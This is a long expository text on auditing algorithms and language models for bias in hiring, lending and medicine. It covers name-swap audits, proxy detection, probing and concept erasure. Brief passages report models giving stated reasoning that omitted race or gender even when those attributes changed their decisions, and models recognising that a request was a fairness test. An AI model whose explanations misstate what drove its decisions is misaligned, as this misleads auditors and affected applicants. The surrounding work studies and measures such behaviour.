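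Changing one input at a time can also miss the joint influence of several inputs. A program that requires both a high income and a long credit history will still refuse an applicant with neither if only one of the two changes. Datta, Sen and Zick therefore extend the measure to sets of inputs. They can divide a set's influence among its inputs using the Shapley value, which averages how much each input adds to different combinations of the others.

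### Models that agree on ordinary cases

Redrawing inputs at random can create people unlike anyone in the training data, and training places few limits on what a model does with them. Sen, Mardziel and colleagues (2018), in *Supervising Feature Influence*, illustrate the problem with credit decisions based on age and income. In their example, young people have low incomes and older people have high ones. To simplify it, suppose half the past applicants are young with low incomes, half are older with high incomes, and no one else has ever applied. Three models might then make these decisions:

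| Applicant | Uses income only | Uses age only | Requires both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Young, low income | refuse | refuse | refuse |
| Older, high income | approve | approve | approve |
| Young, high income | approve | refuse | refuse |
| Older, low income | refuse | approve | refuse |

The models make the same decision for every past applicant, so training for accuracy does not favor any of them. But redrawing an applicant's age changes the decision with probability 0 for the income-only model, 0.5 for the age-only model and 0.25 for the model that requires both.

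The theorem of Sen and colleagues makes this general. Choose any set of unusual cases. Let ε be the share of ordinary cases that belong to the set, and let γ be the probability that redrawing the input moves an ordinary case into it. For any model h, there are then two other models that each agree with h on at least 1 − ε of ordinary cases, such that

```
influence in one model    ≥ γ/2
influence in the other    ≤ 1 − γ/2
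```

In the example, the unusual cases are the last two rows, so ε is 0 and γ is 0.5. The theorem guarantees that one model has an influence of at least 0.25 and another has an influence of at most 0.75. The proof uses models that answer the unusual cases by tossing a coin. When redrawing the input moves a person into the unusual set, such a model changes its answer half the time on average, so at least one of these models has an influence of at least γ/2.

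An auditor can't distinguish the three models using only real records, but can by creating pairs. The result may not hold after retraining, because the next version could be equally accurate but rely on age very differently. Every new version therefore needs its own audit. If a violation appears only in unusual pairs, the auditor should also report how common people like those in the pairs are among real applicants.

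Sen and colleagues prove that if two models disagree on at most ε₁ of the ordinary cases and ε₂ of the altered ones, an input's influence on the two models differs by at most ε₁ + ε₂. As a partial remedy, they therefore ask an expert to label some altered cases, which they add to the training data. The expert has to decide the right answer for, say, a young applicant with a high income, because the past data can't provide it.

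### Hiring audits of language models

Audits of language models disagree about how much race and gender matter, and sometimes about which group the models favor.

*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) tested 14 models on 24,024 pairs of applicants for real entry-level jobs in the United States. The profiles in each pair differed only in the applicant's name, one typical of Black Americans and the other of White Americans. GPT-3.5 Turbo, from 2023, invited applicants with White names more often. Every later model tested either had no significant gap or favored Black names.

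| Model | Pairs with different decisions | Gap in interview rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 1,396 (5.8%) | 2.1 points in favor of White names |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3,643 (15.2%) | 3.0 points in favor of Black names |
| Gemma 4 31B | 547 (2.3%) | 0.7 points in favor of Black names |

The gap is much smaller than the number of changed decisions because changes in opposite directions cancel out. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, 953 pairs favored the White name and 443 favored the Black name. Gemma had the fewest changed decisions of the newer models, so even the four newer models with no significant gap gave different answers in at least 2.3 percent of pairs. Gao and colleagues ran the models at temperature 0 and treated them as deterministic. If the models were deterministic, every changed decision violates noninterference for the name. But the researchers reached the models through outside services,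 so some of the changes may be random. Rerunning unchanged profiles would have shown how many changes were random.

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, gave models real résumés and instructions not to discriminate. The models showed almost no bias with a simple prompt, but the gaps grew when the researchers made the task more realistic by adding a company's name, location and description of its culture. In one test, the gap for Mistral Small 24B rose from 2 to 11 percent in favor of Black candidates. Across all tests, differences in interview rates reached 12 percent and consistently favored Black and female candidates.

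These gaps were hard to predict. When GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini answered only yes or no, adding information about Meta to the prompt produced racial gaps of 6 to 9 percent. Asking the models to reason first removed the gaps, but they returned when the prompt also included an instruction to accept only the top 10 percent of candidates. Removing the phrases about diversity from Meta's description made little difference.

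The wording of a job advertisement can also affect how a model treats candidates. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) found that some models favored non-White candidates when a posting used inclusive language, and some penalized them when it used language about cultural fit.

Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, reached a different result with five newer models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. They made 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and emergency medicine. Each model rated applications one at a time, made yes-or-no decisions, and ranked four candidates. They planned 36 comparisons between groups. Because about two would look significant by chance at the usual 5 percent level, they corrected for the number of tests, and none of the 36 remained significant.

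To check that the audit could detect a difference, they also planted a disparity of 0.50 in the rankings, and the audit measured 0.48. For hiring, the data ruled out a ranking penalty for Black names of more than about 0.05 of a position. The limits for lending and emergency medicine were looser, at about 0.13 and 0.23. By comparison, candidates listed first gained about 0.11 of a position, which was at least roughly as large as any demographic effect in the study.

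Some of the rankings gave no information about bias because the models ranked all four applications as equal every time. This happened when the applications differed only in name, and also when they differed only in a hobby or neighborhood. When asked afterward what such a request was for, the models usually identified it as a test of fairness or bias. Vohra and Ravikiran therefore based their ranking results on groups of candidates with different qualifications, balanced so that each race appeared equally often at each quality level.

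That balance is hard to keep. In one check, the two groups of names were attached to different applications in part of the data, which made it seem that rewording the instructions made the models less favorable to Black names. The effect disappeared when the researchers compared names on the same applications.

### Audits in lending and medicine

*Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (2026) compared 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications. The two applications in each pair had the same finances, but one had a name typical of Black Americans and the other a name typical of White Americans. As with the newer hiring models, the decisions appeared fair, but measurements inside the models still showed bias.

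*Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (Young and Matthews, 2026) tested 17 language models in 24 configurations on descriptions of patients in pain. The study gave each case eight identities, combining four races with two sexes, and either stated the identity directly or signaled it through a name. None of the 1,386 comparisons remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons, although about 69 would look significant by chance without it. The models' pain ratings differed by less than one point on a scale from 0 to 10.

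The evidence on opioid prescriptions was weaker, because it came from a smaller study in the same paper that could not rule out differences of about 20 percentage points, which would matter a lot to patients. In these tests, the choice of model and settings affected the results far more than the patient's identity did. The same White male patients received the high opioid dose in 6 percent of responses from one configuration and 93 percent from another.

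An earlier audit of emergency care by Young and Matthews seems to conflict with this. Swapping the patient's gender changed 9.9 to 43.8 percent of decisions, depending on the model. These rates are hard to interpret without knowing how often the same model changes its decision on identical inputs.

These results can all be correct because the audits used different models, prompts and decisions. The newer audits are reassuring about average differences under simple prompts. But Vohra and Ravikiran used minimal prompts, and Gao and colleagues gave only basic details of each job, so neither audit shows how newer models would behave with the company descriptions that caused large gaps in 2025. An employer should test its own model with its full prompt, and repeat the test when the model or prompt changes.

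### What a name changes

Swapping names directly tests a rule that bars the use of the name itself, because any response to the name violates the rule, whatever the reason for it. If the rule bars the use of race, the test is indirect, because a name may also suggest a person's social class or whether they were born abroad. An auditor who uses only one name for each group can't separate the effect of the group from the effect of that particular name.

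The model may not connect the name with race. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues, 2026) tested how often three models could infer a user's race from different cues. When the prompt stated that the user was Black, GPT-5.2 and Llama 3.1 inferred this more than 99 percent of the time. From names typical of Black Americans, GPT-5.2 inferred it in 9 to 36 percent of cases, depending on the list of names, and Llama in 5 to 11 percent. A null result from a name swap could therefore mean that the model ignores race or that it didn't infer race from the name.

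The researchers also used 14.8 million prompts to compare the models' advice on health, salaries and the law when a name, a dialect, an earlier conversation or a direct statement indicated race. In eight of the nine combinations of model and topic, at least two of these cues led to clearly opposite conclusions about which race received better outcomes. An audit using only one cue would have differed from the majority of cues on the direction of racial bias 32 percent of the time.

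Using dialect to signal a user's race can change more than the race a model infers. OLMo 2 never inferred that a user was Black from African American English, yet it had the largest dialect-related differences of the three models. It apparently responded to the wording rather than to race. These differences would still matter to people who write that way, but they are not evidence that the model uses race as a category. Critics who doubt that race can be treated as a separate cause would expect such difficulties.

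An audit that changes only names can also miss other sources of the same information. Karvonen and Marks removed identifying details from résumés and added membership in a college alumni group. The models favored applicants linked to Howard University and Morehouse College, both historically Black institutions, over those linked to Georgetown and Emory. A college also suggests prestige and location, so this comparison, like one based on names, doesn't isolate race. The best available approach is to use several names for each group and several kinds of cue, and to report each result separately.

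If the rule permits some causal paths, the auditor also needs a causal graph. Kareem and Çeliktaş (2026), in *Causal Evidentiary Governance for High-Risk Machine Learning Systems*, simulated 10,000 credit applicants and measured how often a decision changed when gender changed only along forbidden paths. With direct discrimination in the data, the rate was 43 percent. When they left the arrow from gender to the decision out of the graph, the measured rate fell to 1.2 percent, the same as without discrimination. Their system also digitally signs a record of each decision and the graph used to assess it. The signature makes later tampering detectable, but it doesn't show whether the graph was correct.

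### Why a model's own explanation is not enough

Having a language model explain each decision takes much less computation than running thousands of input pairs, but an explanation comes from a single run, so it can't replace a comparison of two runs. The explanation is also another output of the same model, which may have learned in training to produce acceptable reasons whether or not they determined the decision.

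Karvonen and Marks checked whether a model's explanations mentioned known influences on its decisions. They found 63 résumés for which changing the candidate's apparent race or gender had changed Claude 4 Sonnet's decision. The model wrote out its reasoning each time but never mentioned race or gender, so a reviewer who read only the reasoning would have missed their influence.

A model's explanation can also include reasons that don't control its decision. *Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* (2026) studied language models that decide whether patients are eligible for clinical trials. When a model rejected a patient, the researchers edited the medical record so that the stated reasons no longer applied, then ran the model again. The most consistent of the existing methods tested changed its decision in only 65 percent of cases, and another in 49 percent.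 Some of the edits may have been faulty, since a clinician found about 80 percent of a sample valid. Even so, rejected patients could not rely on the stated reasons to learn what would make them eligible.

An explanation can still help an auditor decide what to test. If a model's explanation for rejecting an applicant is a two-year gap in employment, the auditor can fill the gap and run the application again. The auditor should also change the applicant's name, even if it isn't part of the explanation.

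## Finding proxies inside a trained model

An employer can make a hiring model pass any name-swap audit by deleting names from résumés before the model reads them, but the model may still infer an applicant's gender or ethnicity from the remaining text. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (Tan, Khoo and colleagues, 2026) turned 100 neutral résumés into 4,000 variants for employers in Singapore. The variants had no names and signaled ethnicity and gender only through details such as languages, hobbies and volunteering. Language models recovered both attributes with high accuracy, and the outcomes favored résumés with markers associated with Chinese and Caucasian men.

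A loan program that never receives an applicant's race may still reconstruct it from the zip code. To find out whether it does, an auditor has to examine the steps between the input and the decision.

### Four loan programs

*Proxy Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems* (Datta, Fredrikson et al., 2017) illustrates the problem with the example of a bank deciding whom to offer a loan. In a simplified version, four zip codes are equally common. Everyone in w1 and w2 is white, and everyone in b1 and b2 is Black. Half of each group has shown a high interest in borrowing.

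| Program | Who gets an offer | Changing race alone matters | Changing zip code alone matters | Offer rate, white and Black |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit | white applicants | yes | no | 100% and 0% |
| Inferred | w1 and w2 | no | yes | 100% and 0% |
| Unrelated | w1 and b1 | no | yes | 50% and 50% |
| Masked | high interest in w1 and w2, low interest in b1 and b2 | no | yes | 50% and 50% |

The masked program offers loans to white applicants who want them and to Black applicants who probably don't. Unlike the unrelated program, it sorts applicants by race, yet both programs give the same results in all three tests. An auditor who compared only applicants with a strong interest in loans would see the difference, but would first have to suspect that interest mattered.

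### The definition of proxy use

Datta and colleagues split a program into one part, which computes an intermediate result X, and the rest, which uses X to reach the decision. The program has proxy use of an attribute Z if some part meets two conditions:

- Association: X and Z predict each other in the population.
- Influence: changing X, with everything else fixed, can change the decision.

The second condition is a violation of noninterference with X as the barred input. The first requires prediction in both directions because almost any attribute can be predicted from enough inputs taken together. In this example, a person's zip code is enough to infer their race, but their race only narrows the zip code to two. If one-way prediction were enough, the unrelated program would count as using race.

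Real proxies are rarely perfect, so Datta and colleagues also measure both conditions. Write H(X|Z) for the uncertainty about X, in bits, that remains once Z is known, and H(X,Z) for the uncertainty about the two together. Then

```
association = 1 − (H(X|Z) + H(Z|X)) / H(X,Z)
```

This is 0 if X and Z are independent and 1 if each determines the other. Influence is the probability that replacing X with its value for another randomly chosen person changes the decision. This definition applies quantitative input influence to part of the program instead of an input.

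Written as a decision tree, the masked program is

```
if zip code is w1 or w2:
    offer a loan if interest is high
otherwise:
    offer a loan if interest is low
```

| Part | Association with race | Influence |
|---|---|---|
| Test of whether the zip code is w1 or w2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Test of interest in the first branch | 0 | 0.25 |
| Whole program | 0 | 0.5 |

Only the zip-code test scores above 0 on both measures. A search for influence alone would also flag the test of applicants' interest, which is unrelated to race. A search for association alone would flag a harmless program that ran the same zip-code test but offered loans to high-interest applicants in both branches, because the test would still have an association of 1 even though its influence would be 0.

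### Finding and repairing a proxy

The detection method calculates both numbers for every part of the program and reports the parts for which both exceed chosen thresholds. A person then decides whether each reported use is acceptable. If it isn't, the repair method tries replacing the part, or something close to it in the program, with a constant. Among the replacements that bring association or influence below its threshold, the method keeps the one that reduces accuracy the least. For example, replacing the zip-code test in the masked program with "true" would make the program offer a loan to everyone with high interest.

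In *Use Privacy in Data-Driven Systems*, Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues (2017) apply the same definition to privacy, for example to a store that infers from a customer's purchases that she is pregnant. They prove that the detection method finds every case that meets their definition and that the repair removes each case a person has rejected.

They also tried the method on a decision tree that predicts income from census data, as a bank might when deciding whether to approve loans. They had removed gender before training, but the first test in the tree used relationship status, whose values include "husband" and "wife". The repair left that test in place and replaced a later test, on education, with a constant, which reduced the influence of relationship status below the threshold. The repaired tree could therefore still use gender slightly.

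The definition depends on how a program is written. Datta and colleagues prove that this is unavoidable, because no definition based only on a program's inputs and outputs can satisfy four reasonable requirements at once. The difficulty is that a program can use a proxy in a way that cancels out its effect on the decision. Suppose one input records a coin toss, and another records whether the toss matches the applicant's race, with each coded as 0 or 1. A program could compute race from the two inputs, then combine race with the second input to recover the coin toss, and base its decision on the toss. This program computes and uses race, but it makes the same decisions as a program that reads only the coin toss.

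A lender could exploit this by rewriting its program to hide a proxy. Datta and colleagues therefore assume that the operator cooperates with the auditor.

### Reading an attribute and depending on it

A neural network has no labeled tests to inspect. Each layer produces a list of numbers, called its activity, and an attribute may be spread across thousands of these numbers. Datta and colleagues' software supports decision trees, linear models and similar programs, and it can miss a proxy made of many parts that each have little influence.

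For a network, researchers test association by training a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict the attribute from the network's activity. To test influence, they have to change the activity and see whether the output changes. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) removed the information a probe had found in BERT, an early language model, and measured the effect on BERT's predictions. The probe's accuracy on a property did not correlate with how much BERT's predictions depended on that property.

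In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied a probe for truthfulness in Gemma 2 9B, a Google model that they had instructed to answer deceptively. They split the model's activity into thousands of features, then ranked the features by their weight in the probe and by how strongly the model's choice between "true" and "false" responded to them. Removing features that ranked high on both lists changed up to 27 percent of answers. Removing the same number of features that ranked high only for the probe changed 6 percent, compared with 1 percent for random features. Yet removing the probe-only features shifted the probe's reading about five times as much as removing the shared ones, which shows that the probe relied heavily on information that the model barely used.

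The mortgage study *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* found a similar gap for race. Gemma 3 12B approved 27.27 percent of applications with White names and 27.13 percent of otherwise identical ones with Black names. Only 22 of the 1,500 pairs had different decisions, with 12 favoring the White name and 10 the Black name. But the average difference in the model's internal activity between the two groups grew from almost nothing in the first layer to a large amount in the second-to-last.

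The researchers then added this difference to the activity for 32 approved applicants with White names. When they added it at 40 times its normal size in some of the middle layers, the model refused almost all of these applicants. Differences between names of the same race had much less effect. *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* therefore shows that the model could use race to refuse a mortgage, but not that it normally does, because no real applicant's name changes the activity that much.

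The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes a more natural intervention called activation patching. The researcher runs the model on two inputs and replaces the part of the activity that the probe reads in the second run with the same part from the first. If the second decision changes to match the first, that part is enough to carry the influence.

Finding no effect is harder to interpret. *Interventional Probing in High Dimensions* (2023) removed the information probes had found about the labels that determine the correct answer, but performance did not fall. The model must have needed that information, so some of it presumably remained in a form the probes did not detect.

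### What linear erasure guarantees

If an attribute influences a decision through a network's activity, a designer can try to erase the attribute from that activity. *LEACE* (2023), short for least-squares concept erasure, presents a method that provably prevents any linear predictor from predicting the attribute better than a constant guess. A linear predictor adds up the numbers in the activity with fixed weights. The guarantee holds for any convex measure of error, including the one that logistic regression minimizes.

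The proof shows that this holds exactly when every group has the same average activity. A linear predictor's average output for a group is its output at the group's average activity, so if the groups have equal average activity, they also have equal average outputs. With a convex measure of error, variation around that average cannot reduce the expected error.

For an attribute with two values, LEACE removes a single direction. Let m be the average activity over everyone, let W be a matrix that rescales the activity so that it varies equally in every direction, and let v be the direction, of length 1, that separates the two group averages after rescaling. For activity x, the steps are

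```
y     = W (x − m)
y′    = y − (v · y) v
new x = m + W⁻¹ y′
```

This edit changes the activity less, on average, than any other linear edit that gives the guarantee. To erase a concept from a whole network, the researchers apply the method to each layer in turn.

A model can still recover an attribute when the group averages are equal. Suppose a number in the activity is always 0 for men and is −1 or 1, with equal probability, for women. Both averages are 0, so LEACE has nothing to remove, but squaring the number reveals everyone's gender. Later layers of a network are nonlinear and could do the same. Even a simple cutoff can separate the groups in part, since a lender that approved everyone with a value above 0.5 would approve half the women and none of the men.

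He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, identify a more basic conflict. Suppose 60 percent of the men and 40 percent of the women in a dataset are qualified for a job. Let a₁ be the average activity for qualified people and a₀ the average for unqualified people, and suppose these are the same for both genders. The averages for men and women then differ by

```
(0.6 − 0.4) × (a₁ − a₀)
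```

LEACE requires this difference to be 0. It can achieve that only by making a₁ equal to a₀, which removes the linear signal about qualifications, or by making equally qualified men and women look different on average. Noninterference compares people with the same permitted inputs, so LEACE's guarantee is closer to equal acceptance rates than to equal treatment.

He and colleagues found this problem in hospital X-rays, where the permitted task was to diagnose a collapsed lung and the sensitive fact was whether the patient had a chest tube. After erasure, an attacker who used only the processed images was worse at predicting who had a tube than one who guessed from the diagnosis. The images still revealed who had a tube among patients with the same diagnosis, though an ordinary audit might have counted the erasure as a success. A version of LEACE that equalizes averages within each diagnosis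 recovered most of the accuracy lost under ordinary LEACE, without leaking much more. Both guarantees cover only the data used to calculate the edit, so they may not hold for new patients.

Nonlinear methods can remove more. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) tested one on a dataset of biographies. Afterward, three kinds of nonlinear probe identified gender with 54.3 to 56.8 percent accuracy, compared with 53.7 percent for always guessing the more common gender. They could still identify the person's profession about three-quarters of the time. These are good results, but the paper warns that one kind of probe may miss what another would find.

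### Removing race and gender from hiring decisions

Karvonen and Marks used a related edit on the hiring models whose bias had appeared when prompts included realistic company details. They calculated a race direction and a gender direction from a separate set of artificial prompts. During each hiring decision, they then fixed the activity's position along both directions, in every layer and for every token. For a direction u of length 1 and activity x, the edit is

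```
new x = x − (x · u − b) u
```

where b is the midpoint between the two groups' average positions. If those averages were 4 and 2, everyone would get a 3.

Before the edit, interview rates differed by up to 12 percent between groups. Afterward, the gap was typically under 1 percent and always below 2.5 percent in the four open-weight models tested. The edit also worked when a college affiliation was the only hint of an applicant's race, even though the race direction came from prompts that did not use colleges. This suggests that the models represent race similarly whether they infer it from a name or a college.

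The edit lowered scores on a test of general knowledge by 0.1 points for Mistral Small 24B and 3.7 points for Gemma 3 12B. Setting the position to 0 instead of the midpoint left the Gemma 3 models unable to give valid answers. In tests where the models had shown no bias, the edit changed average acceptance rates by at most 1.8 percent.

This is the strongest evidence so far that an internal edit can reduce bias where instructions fail. But the study measured differences in group rates, so it doesn't show how many individual decisions still depended on race or gender. It also covered only two racial groups and two genders. *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring* (2026) tested 29 models and found that they favored female and Black candidates but penalized disabled ones. Karvonen and Marks did not design their edit to remove a disability penalty.

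In *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, Fuentes and Mueller (2026) found another route that such edits might miss, a direction in a model's activity that represents a person's expertise. They tested it on résumés from the same hiring task. Moving Gemma 2 2B's activity up this direction raised its hiring rate from 49.6 to 74.6 percent, and moving it down lowered the rate to 24.8 percent. In a separate test, models answered career questions from users who stated their race, gender or income. These details shifted the models' activity along the expertise direction, even though the complexity of the answers barely changed with race or gender. The shifts did not always follow stereotypes, since one model placed low-income, Hispanic and Black users higher on the expertise direction.

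An employer wants a model to consider an applicant's expertise. If the applicant's race shifts the model's estimate of that expertise, deleting the expertise direction would remove both the bias and the information the employer needs.

### When a proxy is a legitimate predictor

Many useful predictors are correlated with a barred attribute, so a rule against all of them would leave little to base a decision on. Income is correlated with age, for example, but Sen and colleagues note that a lender may be justified in using income even if it leads to different approval rates by age. The lender might not be able to justify using zip code. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) found that correcting a scoring program narrowed the gap between groups but did not close it, because measures of merit were correlated with protected attributes.

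Datta and colleagues accept this objection, so their method has a person judge each proxy it finds. In a tree trained on Japanese credit data without gender, they found that the first test, for unemployment, was more strongly associated with gender than the final decision was. They suggest that a lender could defend the test as a business necessity. They also note that US law does not treat hairstyle as a proxy for race, even where the two are highly correlated, because people choose their hairstyles.

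Human judgment seems unavoidable here, because income and zip code can have the same association and influence but differ in the lender's reasons for using them. But the person judging a part of the model needs to know what it measures. In a decision tree they can read a label such as "relationship status", but a direction in a language model has no label, and one calculated from names might also carry information about social class or age. *Tracing the Latent Threads* (2026) found that models represent race and ethnicity through several distinct features, and concluded that researchers have to locate them separately in each model. It also argues that these features are not a problem in themselves, and that bias comes from using them where race is irrelevant.

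### What internal evidence adds to an audit

Looking inside a model can reveal a proxy whose effects cancel out in the acceptance rates, as in the masked loan program, and show the developer which part to change. It can also suggest how a model that behaves fairly might fail under other conditions. *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* tested this by having a second model search for mortgage instructions that would disadvantage applicants with Black names without asking for discrimination. Under the most effective instructions, which told the model to consider the applicant's name, Gemma 3 approved 37.6 percent of applicants with White names and 10.0 percent of those with Black names. The two sets of instructions that did not mention names produced gaps of about 8 and 2 percentage points. Training 5,888 of the model's 12 billion parameters, for less than a dollar, also removed its even-handedness.

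Internal tests can also miss a model's use of race. In the same study, a sparse autoencoder, a common tool for splitting a model's activity into understandable features, produced no feature that clearly represented race, even though adding the race difference to the activity had reversed decisions. Internal tests also require access to the model's weights, so an employer that buys decisions from a commercial service usually can't run them.

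Fixing a direction would guarantee noninterference only if all the attribute's influence passed through it. Nobody has proved this for a language model, which may also encode the same information in other directions or nonlinearly. After editing a hiring model, an employer should therefore repeat the paired-input audit and count the individual decisions that change.
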